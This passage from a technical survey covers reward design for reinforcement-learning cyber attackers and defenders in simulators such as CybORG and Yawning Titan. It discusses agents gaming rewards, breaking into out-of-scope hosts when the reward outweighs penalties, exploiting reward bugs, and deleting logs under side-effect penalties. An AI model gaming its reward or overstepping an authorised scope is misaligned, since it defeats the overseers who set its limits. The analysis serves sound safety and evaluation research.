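A sparse reward is 0 except for a few outcomes, such as reaching the target. A dense reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step. Dense rewards usually make learning faster, but they can change what the agent learns to do unless they are derived from a potential function.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) ran the most thorough comparison of the two in network security, in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained defending agents against scripted attackers in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator that models a network as connected nodes, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge.

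They compared five rewards. The table gives the reward per step.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | both of the above |
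| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised node, plus penalties for the defender's own actions | the challenge's standard reward |

Agents trained on different rewards can't be compared by the reward they earn, so Bates and colleagues needed a separate measure. They also wanted to count break-ins that the simulators hide. In one step, the attacker may take a node and the defender may then restore it, so that the node looks safe when the simulator calculates the reward. Their ground-truth score for step t is

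Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

where m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step and m_end is the number at the end. If three nodes are compromised in the middle of a step and two at the end, the score is 3. A lower score is better for the defender.

For each combination of reward and setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The networks in Yawning Titan were lines of 2 to 50 nodes. The attacker entered at a fixed node and attacked in 90 per cent of steps, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender could scan, restore a node or, in the larger set of actions, place a decoy. They also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first. The results below are for agents trained with PPO that could use decoys.

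| Reward | Score over all networks and orders | Score on 50 nodes, attacker first | Optimal agents out of 25, attacker first | Score on 50 nodes, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 25 | 27.0 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 25 | 18.0 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 0 | 33.1 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 12.53 | 0 | 32.4 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 10.05 | 0 | 31.4 |

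On the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, every agent trained with either of the two rewards for a clean network learned the best possible defence, while none of the 50 agents trained with dense rewards did. A random move order was much harder for all the agents. Even then, the best agent under each of the two clean-network rewards scored 0.94, so good policies existed but training did not find them reliably.

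The sparse negative reward did worst, so sparsity alone isn't enough. An agent receives that reward only when it has lost every node, so as it improves, it receives the reward less often and has less to learn from. Positive values don't explain the sparse positive reward's advantage either. When Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from that reward on every step, so that it was never positive, agents on 10-node networks did about as well as before. A dense reward with only positive values did about as well as the other dense rewards.

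### The MiniCAGE results

The advantage was smaller in the more realistic simulator and came with a serious drawback. The table shows averages for agents trained with PPO, with counts given per 100-step episode.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Ground-truth score, worst 5 per cent | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
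| Privileged access to user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access, total | 22.28 | 28.82 | 14.87 | 34.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Restore actions by the defender | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |

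Compared with the standard reward, the sparse positive reward cut the attacker's privileged access from 34.12 to 22.28 per episode. It also kept about 93 per cent of the remaining access in the user subnet, where an intruder can do the least damage. But disruptions of the operational server, the outcome the challenge penalises most, rose from 0.03 to 0.28 per episode.

Which defender is better depends on how harmful privileged access is compared with a disruption. The sparse reward prevented 11.84 cases of privileged access and allowed 0.25 more disruptions, or about 47 cases prevented for each extra disruption. An organisation that could tolerate a short outage might accept this, but one whose server controls a production line might not.

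Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse agents. They argue that the standard reward distorts the defence by making user hosts hardly worth restoring, because restoring any host subtracts 1, the same penalty as leaving a user host compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on the standard reward made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise hosts. The sparse positive agents restored less often, although nothing penalised them for restoring, and made 63 of their 66 restores on user hosts. Bates and colleagues concede that letting the attacker have the enterprise hosts may be the best way to protect the operational server regardless of other losses, but they consider that unacceptable in a real network.

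The evidence that sparse positive rewards lower risk is weaker in MiniCAGE than in Yawning Titan. The average scores, 1.29 and 1.41, are close, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the sparse positive agents had about three compromised hosts at a time, compared with about two for the standard agents. Agents trained with a deep Q-network showed the same pattern.

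The sparse positive agents had a worse mean under the challenge's own scoring (−1.37 per step, against −0.99) but a better median. Bates and colleagues attribute the worse mean to disruptions of the server. The table doesn't support this, because 0.28 disruptions at 10 points each reduce the score by only about 0.03 per step. Most of the gap must have another cause, or the two sets of figures describe different agents. It is also unclear why the sparse positive-negative agents, which lost a point for every disruption, allowed more of them than the agents that didn't.

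### What carries over to attackers

A defender starts each episode in or near the state it wants to preserve, an uncompromised network, so even an untrained defender can earn the sparse positive reward almost at once. An attacker starts as far from its goal as possible and may need hundreds of attempts just to get into the network. Bates and colleagues partly attribute their results to the defender's favourable start and don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general. Their results therefore don't show that a target-only reward, which is also sparse, is best for attackers.

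Their test of subtracting a constant doesn't apply to NASim either. Every defensive episode lasted 100 steps, so the change lowered every policy's return by the same amount. A NASim episode ends when the agent takes the last target, so a longer attack collects the constant more times. If the running example gave the attacker an extra 4 per step, each attempt would earn 1 instead of losing 3. Taking all five hosts would return 111.1, compared with 106.7 for the shortest route, and stalling until just before the step limit would return even more.

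None of the dense rewards were potential-based, so the study is not evidence against potential-based shaping either. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for a defender that sees only part of the network.

The counts of privileged access don't measure spread. MiniCAGE has only 13 hosts, so many of the 34.12 cases per episode must be the attacker retaking hosts that the defender had restored. A defender that never restores anything could have a low count and a fully compromised network. The sparse negative agents had the lowest count and the worst ground-truth score. The ground-truth score can also miss spread, because it counts only the hosts an attacker holds at one time. An attacker that took ten hosts in turn and lost each one before taking the next would never score above 1.

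Only the study's method applies to attackers. It evaluates agents by a measure that doesn't depend on their training reward. The earlier study by Bates and colleagues compared rewards by the challenge's score alone, and the 2026 paper calls that study's results inconclusive. A similar experiment on attackers could train agents with no shaping, with a flat bonus of 20 per host and with a distance potential, and count the distinct hosts each compromised. For the running example, the counts predicted by arithmetic are three, five and three, but nobody has published such a test.

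## Scripted and trained attackers in CybORG

The best-known attackers in CybORG, B-line and Meander from the second CAGE challenge, can't be tested this way because they follow fixed rules and don't learn. Their behaviour therefore can't show what a reward induces, but it gives a baseline for how differently two attackers with the same goal can spread. The challenge's scoring also penalises the defender for a compromised host on every turn.

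### B-line and Meander

The network has five user hosts, three enterprise servers, three operational hosts and an operational server that a factory depends on. The attacker has a permanent foothold on one of the user hosts. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the challenge, the attacker takes each further host by scanning its services, exploiting one of them and escalating to root. An exploit occasionally gives root at once, and escalation fails only if the defender has already removed the attacker. An attacker with root on the operational server can disrupt that server.

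B-line works through a predefined list of hosts that forms the shortest path to the operational server, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). The guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* traces the route through the simulator's code:

1. B-line gains root on one of the other four user hosts.
2. From user host 1 or 2 it moves to enterprise server 1, and from user host 3 or 4 to enterprise server 0.
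3. From either of these it takes enterprise server 2.
4. From there it takes the operational server and disrupts it.

Meander doesn't know the layout. On each turn it takes the first possible action in a fixed order of priority: disrupt the operational server, scan a subnet, scan a host, escalate, exploit. Among actions of the same kind, it picks the one that became available first. As a result, it tries to gain root on every host in a subnet before moving to the next subnet.

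The next table shows what each attacker does when nobody defends the network, as derived from these rules. It leaves out the starting host and the defender's own machine, and assumes that every exploit succeeds but none gives root immediately, and that B-line scans two subnets on the way.

| | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| User hosts | 1 | 4 |
| Enterprise servers | 2 | 3 |
| Operational hosts | 0 | 0 to 3 |
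| Operational server | 1 | 1 |
| Total compromised | 4 | 8 to 11 |
| First turn of disruption | 15 | 31 to 37 |

The number of hosts Meander compromises depends on when it reaches the operational server within the last subnet. If the server is equally likely to come at any position in the attack order there, Meander compromises 9.5 hosts on average, 5.5 more than B-line's four.

Some of these extra hosts are searched and some are surplus. Every user host leads to an enterprise server, so once Meander has root on one user host, the other three are surplus. In the last subnet, an attacker that can't recognise the operational server in advance has to search for it.

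These counts come from descriptions of the scripts, and the descriptions don't fully agree. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes Meander as navigating the network at random. If it can leave a subnet unfinished, it would sometimes take over fewer hosts. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, write that the operational server is accessible only through the operational hosts, which would add a host to B-line's route. But in the Turing Institute's guide, B-line goes straight from enterprise server 2 to the operational server.

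### How the challenge scores a turn

Kiely and colleagues give the defender's reward for each turn as

R = −0.1 (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root. The formula subtracts 1 from "hosts" because the defender can't do anything about the starting host. "Restore" is 1 if the defender restored a machine on that turn, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The Alan Turing Institute's guide gives the same amounts per host: 0.1 for each user or operational host, and 1 for each enterprise server and the operational server.

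The two sources differ on how long a disruption counts. The organisers define "impact" as 1 when the attacker successfully carries out the disruption, which suggests that the attacker must repeat the action every turn. According to the guide, the penalty continues until the defender restores the server, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat the action, although both scripts do.

### What an attacker would learn from the mirror image

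Suppose an attacker trains on the same reward with the signs reversed. It earns 0.1 per turn for a user host, 1 per turn for a server and 10 per turn for disrupting the operational server. The reward doesn't penalize its actions, but each one takes a turn.

If the attacker has to repeat the disruption, it loses a reward of 10 for every turn it spends on another host. Taking one more host requires three turns, one each for a scan, an exploit and an escalation. An attacker that follows B-line's route but also takes the one enterprise server that B-line skips therefore starts its disruptions three turns later and loses 30. In return, it earns 1 per turn for holding a fourth server from turn 17 until the end of the episode. An extra user host would earn only a tenth of that.

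| Length of episode | Net gain from an extra server | Net gain from an extra user host |
|---|---|---|
| 30 turns | −16 | −28.6 |
| 50 turns | +4 | −26.6 |
| 100 turns | +54 | −21.6 |

The organisers used these three lengths. The attacker should stay on the shortest route in the shortest episodes and take the extra server in the longest. At 50 turns, the gain is so small that a discount factor of 0.99 makes it a loss. Taking a user host would make up for the lost turns only in an episode of more than 316 turns.

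If a single disruption of the operational server lasts until the defender restores it, the attacker should go straight to that server, disrupt it on turn 15 and then spend its remaining turns compromising the other hosts. Each additional host adds reward on every turn, and taking it no longer delays anything valuable. Without a defender, the attacker could have root on all 11 hosts by turn 37.

| Length of episode | Hosts taken if the attacker must repeat the disruption | Hosts taken if the disruption lasts |
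|---|---|---|
| 30 turns | 4 | 8 |
| 50 turns | 5 | 11 |
| 100 turns | 5 | 11 |

Both columns use the same reward values, but the best attacker takes either less than half of the network or all of it, depending on one rule about how long a disruption lasts.

A defender changes the calculation. If the attacker has to repeat its disruptions, holding an extra server for only ten turns earns 10 and still loses 30. If the restore penalty is reversed too, the attacker also earns 1 each time the defender restores a machine. If the defender keeps it away from the operational server, the attacker might do well to keep breaking into the same easy user hosts to provoke restores. These conclusions rest on arithmetic alone, and no published experiment tests them.

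### Faults in the reward

These calculations assume that the simulator computes the reward correctly. Emerson and colleagues found a bug in the original version that kept some exploits from reliably triggering the penalty, so an attacker trained on the mirror image would receive no reward for some of its break-ins. It could learn to prefer hosts where the rewarded exploits work, and its score would understate how many hosts it held.

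The fault would matter most in the user subnet, where the attacker can choose between exploits. The guide lists five exploits each for user hosts 3 and 4, but only one, a brute-force attack on the SSH login, for enterprise server 2 and the operational server. Emerson and colleagues also found that some exploits failed on hosts where they should have worked, so even a count of break-ins could differ between the original and the corrected version.

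MiniCAGE, a fast reimplementation, was checked against CybORG by running three simple defenders against both B-line and Meander. Each pairing played 500 episodes of 100 turns, and total rewards in the two simulators had a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence that the scores agree, but the comparison did not include which hosts the attackers held.

### Defenders against the two scripts

B-line does more damage than Meander when there is no defender, although it takes over fewer than half as many hosts. Meander does more damage against a good defender. The table compares the points an undefended network would lose, calculated from the rules above, with the points lost by the entry that did best against Meander. The defended figures are midpoints of the 95 per cent confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues report for 1,000 episodes.

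| Length of episode | B-line, undefended | Meander, undefended | B-line, defended | Meander, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 turns | 224 | 33 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 50 turns | 486 | 291 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| 100 turns | 1,141 | about 1,020 | 13.8 | 16.6 |

Fourteen of the 17 defenders that Kiely and colleagues list lost more points to Meander than to B-line over 100 turns. The weakest of them against Meander lost about 68 points, compared with 24 against B-line.

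B-line is probably easier to stop because it never changes its plan. Kiely and colleagues note that this lets a defender concentrate on the few decoys that work well against it. A decoy takes the defender one turn to set up and usually wastes at least two of the attacker's. Against Meander, the same defender spread its decoys more widely and restored more machines. A trained attacker might learn to avoid the decoys, so these scores may overstate how well the defenders would do against one.

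Foley and colleagues tested how a defender performs against the attacker it did not face in training. Each figure is the average reward over 1,000 episodes of 100 turns.

| Defender | Trained against | Reward against B-line | Reward against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a deeper network | Meander | −24.9 | −17.7 |
| PPO with curiosity, full observations | B-line | −14.4 | −145.3 |
| PPO with curiosity, condensed observations | B-line | −13.0 | −269.6 |

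The defenders trained only against B-line did very badly against an attacker that spreads, while the one trained against Meander coped fairly well with B-line. A likely reason is that B-line gives a defender practice on only a few hosts. But the defenders also differ in design, and training against a wide-ranging attacker doesn't guarantee that a defender will cope with other attackers. An earlier design that Foley and colleagues trained against Meander alone did badly against B-line, averaging −123.9.

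The scripts are so regular that Foley and colleagues could tell them apart with one rule. If the attacker scans two different hosts in the first four turns, it is Meander. The rule was right in all 1,000 of their test episodes, and they used it to choose the right specialist defender for each attack.

Later studies have varied the scripts without replacing them. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds slower versions called Sleepy-B-Line and Sleepy-Meander to imitate the change from an automated attacker to a human one. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* trains its defenders against an attacker that switches at random between two scripted policies with different targets.

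### The attackers in the fourth challenge

*CAGE Challenge 4*, by TTCP, the defence research partnership that runs the competition, describes a much larger network. Its eight defended or contractor zones each have 4 to 16 machines, so an episode can have 32 to 128. The attack begins on a random machine in the contractor network, where the attackers always keep a foothold. New attackers can appear elsewhere when a simulated user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service. Each zone has at most one attacker, which can hold several machines.

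A fast scan takes one turn, an exploit four and an escalation two, so gaining root on a known host takes at least seven turns. The official evaluation runs 100 episodes of 500 turns each.

The attacker in that evaluation is a finite-state machine, a script that chooses its next action based on the stage it has reached. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, list the probabilities for the version they used. For each host, the script tracks whether the host is known, its services are known, or the attacker has user or root access. If the attacker has user access to a host in a subnet it has already scanned, it always escalates its privileges. Once it has root there, it either disrupts the host or degrades its services, with equal probability. It never withdraws from a host. The script has no final target and no rule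 for stopping, so the attacker's spread depends on the time available and on the defenders.

Defenders lose points when users can't do their work, when users connect to a compromised service and when an attacker disrupts a host. Unlike in the second challenge, they don't lose points just because an attacker spreads to more hosts and holds them. The size of each loss depends on the zone and on the phase of a simulated military mission. For example, a disruption in Operational Zone A takes 1 point in the first phase and 10 in the phase when that zone is active.

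An attacker trained on the opposite of this reward would have a reason to break in early. When Operational Zone A becomes active, the communication policy cuts it off from all other zones. An attacker without a foothold there might then be unable to enter, so taking a host in the first phase could be worthwhile even if it brought almost no reward at the time. The same applies to Operational Zone B, which becomes active later. A second host in the same zone would add less. It doesn't allow more disruptions, because each zone has only one attacker and each disruption takes two turns, but it could serve as a backup or let the attacker interfere with another user's work.

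### Attackers trained in CybORG

Researchers have trained attackers in CybORG, but the published results cover the attackers' scores more than the hosts they attacked. *Beyond CAGE* mentions an early study in which a hierarchical agent learned to attack better than a deep Q-network. CLAP, the curiosity-driven attacker described earlier, learned short attacks in the first CAGE challenge, and its evaluation there counted the actions it took.

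In *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, McDonald (2023) trained attackers and defenders together. Training each side only against the other's latest policy can lead to repeating cycles of strategies and counter-strategies. McDonald therefore used fictitious play, in which each new agent trains against a mixture of earlier opponents, so that both sides gradually approach the best possible strategies. He measured exploitability, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best guaranteed return when it faces its worst-case opponent. An attacker with low exploitability could spread widely or narrowly, depending on the reward.

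Hemberg and colleagues extended the fourth challenge so that its attackers could learn too. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of a group of candidates and vary them at random. A candidate was either a table of action probabilities for each stage of an attack or a short program of if-then rules. In one variant, a language model rewrote the programs. Each group had ten candidates, and each test lasted only 75 turns.

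Attackers that evolved against a fixed defender kept improving. When both sides evolved together, each side's best scores were lower and fluctuated more. Attackers encoded as programs earned about ten times as much as those encoded as tables.

Hemberg and colleagues made a comparison that comes close to the difference between B-line and Meander. They gave some attackers a fixed rule for choosing the next host: the most recently discovered, the first discovered or a random one. Choosing the newest host tends to take an attacker deeper into a network, while choosing the oldest makes it work through the hosts it has already found. Attackers using the newest-first rule may have earned slightly more reward, but Hemberg and colleagues are cautious about the difference.

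They report the rewards but not which hosts the attackers took over. The short tests also limited spread, since an attacker that needs at least seven turns per host can gain root on at most ten hosts in 75 turns. The simulation already had the information needed to measure spread, because Hemberg and colleagues had added a function that gives an attacker the number of sessions in which it has root access, updated after every action.

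## Hard limits and several objectives

Training could also limit the number of hosts an attacker controls, separately from the reward. The penalties described so far reduce the same total that the reward for the target increases, so a large enough gain can outweigh them. A separate limit prevents this trade-off or allows it only up to a set amount.

### A budget for out-of-scope break-ins

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework usually credited to Altman's 1999 book on the subject, adds a cost function C and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. This cost is separate from the action costs in the reward. The aim is to find the policy π that

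maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return and J_C is the expected total cost. To enforce a scope, a designer can set C to 1 whenever the agent compromises an out-of-scope host for the first time, and to 0 otherwise. J_C is then the average out-of-scope count per episode. Replacing the 1 with a harm weight for each host would limit weighted harm instead.

The usual definition, as in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discounts costs the same way as rewards. This suits scope limits poorly because, at a discount factor of 0.99, a break-in at step 100 would count as only 0.37 of a host, so an agent could stay within its budget by breaking in late. The calculations below discount neither costs nor rewards.

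### Learning the penalty weight

The most common way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

While λ stays fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λC, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, so any standard algorithm can do the training. The program also updates the weight as training goes on:

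λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls again once it is under.

Suppose the client in the running example declares A2 out of scope, but the reward still gives 10 for every ordinary host. Taking A2 then raises the agent's return by 3.33. Let the budget be 0.1 and η be 1, and suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current weight in each round.

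| Round | Weight λ | Does the agent take A2? | Out-of-scope count | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | yes | 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | yes | 1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | no | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | no | 0 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | no | 0 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 3.3 | yes | 1 | 4.2 |

In round 5 the weight first exceeds 3.33, and the agent does not take A2. The weight then falls until A2 is worth taking again in round 8. After that, the agent takes A2 in one round out of ten. Its average over many rounds matches the budget exactly, but a designer who stopped training in round 18 would have an agent that breaks into A2 in every episode.

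The best policy within this budget takes A2 at random in 10 per cent of episodes and has an expected return of 103.7. No fixed weight makes this policy the only optimal one, because the agent should never take A2 at weights above 3.33, should always take it at weights below 3.33, and does equally well either way at exactly 3.33. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites a proof that the Lagrangian method reaches the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, but a finite run with a fixed step size can keep oscillating, as this one does.

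A budget of 0 avoids the oscillation. The weight rises to 4 in four rounds and stays there, because an agent that never takes A2 is exactly on budget. Zero is also the natural budget for a host that the client has forbidden.

In practice, the agent doesn't find the best policy before each update to the weight. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) therefore changes the weight much more slowly than the policy. According to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), large swings in the weight can make learning unstable.

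That study also reverses the problem by minimising the cost while setting a lower limit on task success. A penetration-testing agent could learn to compromise as few hosts as possible while reaching the target in at least 95 per cent of episodes. This would discourage it from compromising unnecessary hosts as well as out-of-scope ones. It would also let the agent give up on the 5 per cent of episodes that require the most break-ins.

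### What an average allows

A budget of 0.1 permits one out-of-scope host in every tenth episode, or 13 in one episode out of 130. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such limits soft because they apply to the expected total, not to each episode. The budget still caps the frequency of violations, since the average would exceed 0.1 if more than 10 per cent of episodes contained one. Over a year of weekly tests, the budget allows about five unauthorised break-ins.

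Even this holds only if training succeeded and the real network resembles the training networks. An agent that averages 0.1 in a simulator may average far more on a network where the out-of-scope hosts are easier to attack.

### Fixed penalties and sets of trade-offs

A negative host value in NASim works as a fixed penalty. A deduction of 5 for taking A2 deters the agent when A2 is worth 10, but not when it is worth 15, because the agent then gains 8.33 before the deduction. A learned weight would rise past 8.33 without the designer having to calculate that threshold. A fixed weight is simpler and can't oscillate, but *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training with specific weights as only an approximation to the constrained problem.

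*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gets a firmer guarantee from a fixed weight. In its cleaning task, an identity links the cost signal to the agent's true performance, so a hard cap on the cost also guarantees a level of performance. That identity is specific to the task, and a computer network would need its own.

Multi-objective learning does not fix the weights between objectives in advance. The agent's reward is a list with one entry per objective, and the method returns several policies instead of one. The useful policies form the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) applies this method to defenders, and the choice of policy depends on the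 user's priorities.

Suppose ordinary hosts are again worth 10 to an attacker, and both A2 and A3 are out of scope. As before, A2 has a harm weight of 1, and A3, the payroll server, has a harm weight of 10.

| Hosts taken | Return | Weighted harm | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, A1, T | 100.0 | 0 | yes |
| D, A1, A2, T | 103.3 | 1 | yes |
| D, A1, A3, T | 103.3 | 10 | no |
| all five | 106.7 | 11 | yes |

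The Pareto front shows the client how much harm comes with each gain, but someone still has to choose a policy from it. The first gain of 3.33 adds 1 unit of harm, and the second adds 10. A policy on the front may still go out of scope, and two of the three break into forbidden hosts.

### Removing forbidden actions

A designer can also take the forbidden actions away, a technique called action masking. A policy network gives each action a score z_a, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. With a mask m_a that is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the probabilities are

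π(a|s) = m_a exp(z_a) / Σ m_b exp(z_b), summed over all actions b

A forbidden action then has a probability of exactly 0, in training and in testing, whatever reward it would bring.

Masks are already common in this field, but they are used for efficiency. Besides the mismatched attacks in NASimJax, Simon and colleagues mask actions aimed at hosts the agent hasn't discovered or can't reach. They don't mask actions that fail for lack of privileges, because the agent can learn about those from its observations. Masks could also enforce a scope. By Simon and colleagues' formula for the number of actions, a network of five hosts with two operating systems, two vulnerable services and two vulnerable processes has 60 actions, 12 for each host. Masking the 12 aimed at A2 would leave 48.

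The mask guarantees protection only for hosts on its forbidden list. If the list omits A3, an agent that earns 10 for A3 should take it every time. A list of permitted hosts is safer because an omission blocks a legitimate route instead of exposing a forbidden machine. Addresses can also change, and the mask may then protect the wrong host.

A Lagrangian penalty needs the same list because its cost function has to detect violations, but it uses the list during training, while a mask uses it during the attack. A mask can therefore change with each client's scope without retraining, whereas a policy trained to avoid A2 has learned only one scope unless its observations include the scope.

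Masking by target host also misses indirect contact. Even with every action aimed at A2 removed, the agent can still run a subnet scan from D that probes A2. If the client has forbidden scanning as well as access, the simulator has to filter the effects of an action and not just its target.

### When the only route is forbidden

The methods differ most when the task and the scope conflict. Suppose A2 is the only host that leads to T, the client has put A2 out of scope, and ordinary hosts are worth nothing. The attack through D and A2 returns 80. If the agent can end the episode at will, stopping immediately returns 0.

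| Method | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty below 80 | attack through A2 every time |
| Fixed penalty above 80 | stop |
| Learned penalty, budget 0 | stop |
| Learned penalty, budget 0.1 | attack through A2 in 10 per cent of episodes |
| Multi-objective learning | returns both policies and leaves the choice to a person |
| A2 removed from the choices | stop, since T is out of reach |

A penalty of 5 would have kept the agent off A2 when it was only a surplus host worth 10, but now the penalty has to be 16 times as large, or 80. If the agent can't stop and its alternative is 1,000 scans that each subtract 1, the penalty has to exceed 1,080. Oddly, the budget of 0.1 produces an agent that follows the client's instructions in only nine of every ten tests.

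A mask prevents the violation but may lead to pointless break-ins elsewhere. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of the three A hosts leads to T, and each is equally likely. With A2 masked, searching A1 and A3 still has an expected return of 44.4, so the agent should try. In a third of networks, it will compromise D, A1 and A3, all of which are in scope, and never reach the target. An agent that trained without the mask and was masked only in testing could do worse, since it might break into D and then keep attempting attacks that achieve nothing.

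A human tester in this position would ask the client. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) propose something similar for agents in general, where a high penalty could prompt a request for feedback instead of just lowering the reward. They think this would be most useful when the task reward and the penalty conflict. In the example, the agent would report that the only route runs through A2 and wait for an answer.

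### Published work on attackers

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no penetration-testing study that uses constrained learning to keep an attacker within a scope, so these calculations cannot be compared here with measured violation rates. The search found only one multi-objective attacker, CLAP, in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*. CLAP's second objective rewarded extra footholds, and reversing its sign would make the same method search for attackers that reach the target through few hosts.

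*RedRFT* (2025) poses red teaming as a constrained problem with a cost budget, but the term does not refer to penetration testing there. The agent is a language model that writes adversarial prompts for other models and has no hosts to compromise.

### General penalties for side effects

All of these methods need someone to specify what the agent must avoid. Research on side effects, meaning damage that the task didn't call for and the reward doesn't mention, has tried to do without such a list. The usual approach subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

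R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ d(s_t, b_t)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, b_t is a baseline state, and d measures how far the current state is from that baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the departure by the options the agent has destroyed:

d(s_t, b_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), summed over all states s

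Here R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. They use a penalty instead of a constraint because some tasks require irreversible steps. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, however large the reward. The penalty's flexibility is useful for ordinary side effects but is a weakness for authorisation, because the reward for a valuable enough target would outweigh the penalty for accessing a forbidden host.

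The choice of baseline can also create new problems:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one test it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break.
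- If the baseline is what would have happened had it skipped only its latest action, neither problem arises, but the penalty then has to look ahead to catch delayed damage.

Lindner and colleagues point out that undoing one's work is sometimes desirable. A penalty for departing from the baseline could encourage an attacker to remove its own backdoors after a test, which is proper cleanup, but also to delete the logs, which destroys the client's evidence.

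The measure of departure from the baseline matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. If the baseline is a clean network and no break-in can be undone, this penalty reaches its maximum when the agent compromises its first host, and compromising a hundred more does not increase it.

Relative reachability does distinguish one break-in from many, but on a network it can fail for another reason. Suppose each host in the running example is either clean or under the attacker's control, which gives 16 possible states, all reachable from the start. Each permanent break-in reduces the number still reachable, and if T ends the episode, only the final state remains. If each penalty compares the latest action with skipping it, and there is no discounting, the penalties for any completed attack add up to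 15/16, whichever hosts the agent took on the way. The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so no value of λ makes the agent leave A2 and A3 alone.

If the episode continues after T, the total is 12/16 for the three-host attack and still 15/16 for all five hosts. With ordinary hosts worth 10 and no penalty for doing nothing, the agent should leave both extra hosts alone when λ is above about 36 and attack nothing when it is above about 133. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be very small. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

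Scale is another obstacle. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond small grid worlds. A network of 16 hosts with three access levels each has about 43 million states and nearly two quadrillion pairs.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The reward becomes

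R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where Q_i is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. This suits an attacker, because root on another host mostly adds to what it can do. Relative reachability in the form above ignores such gains.

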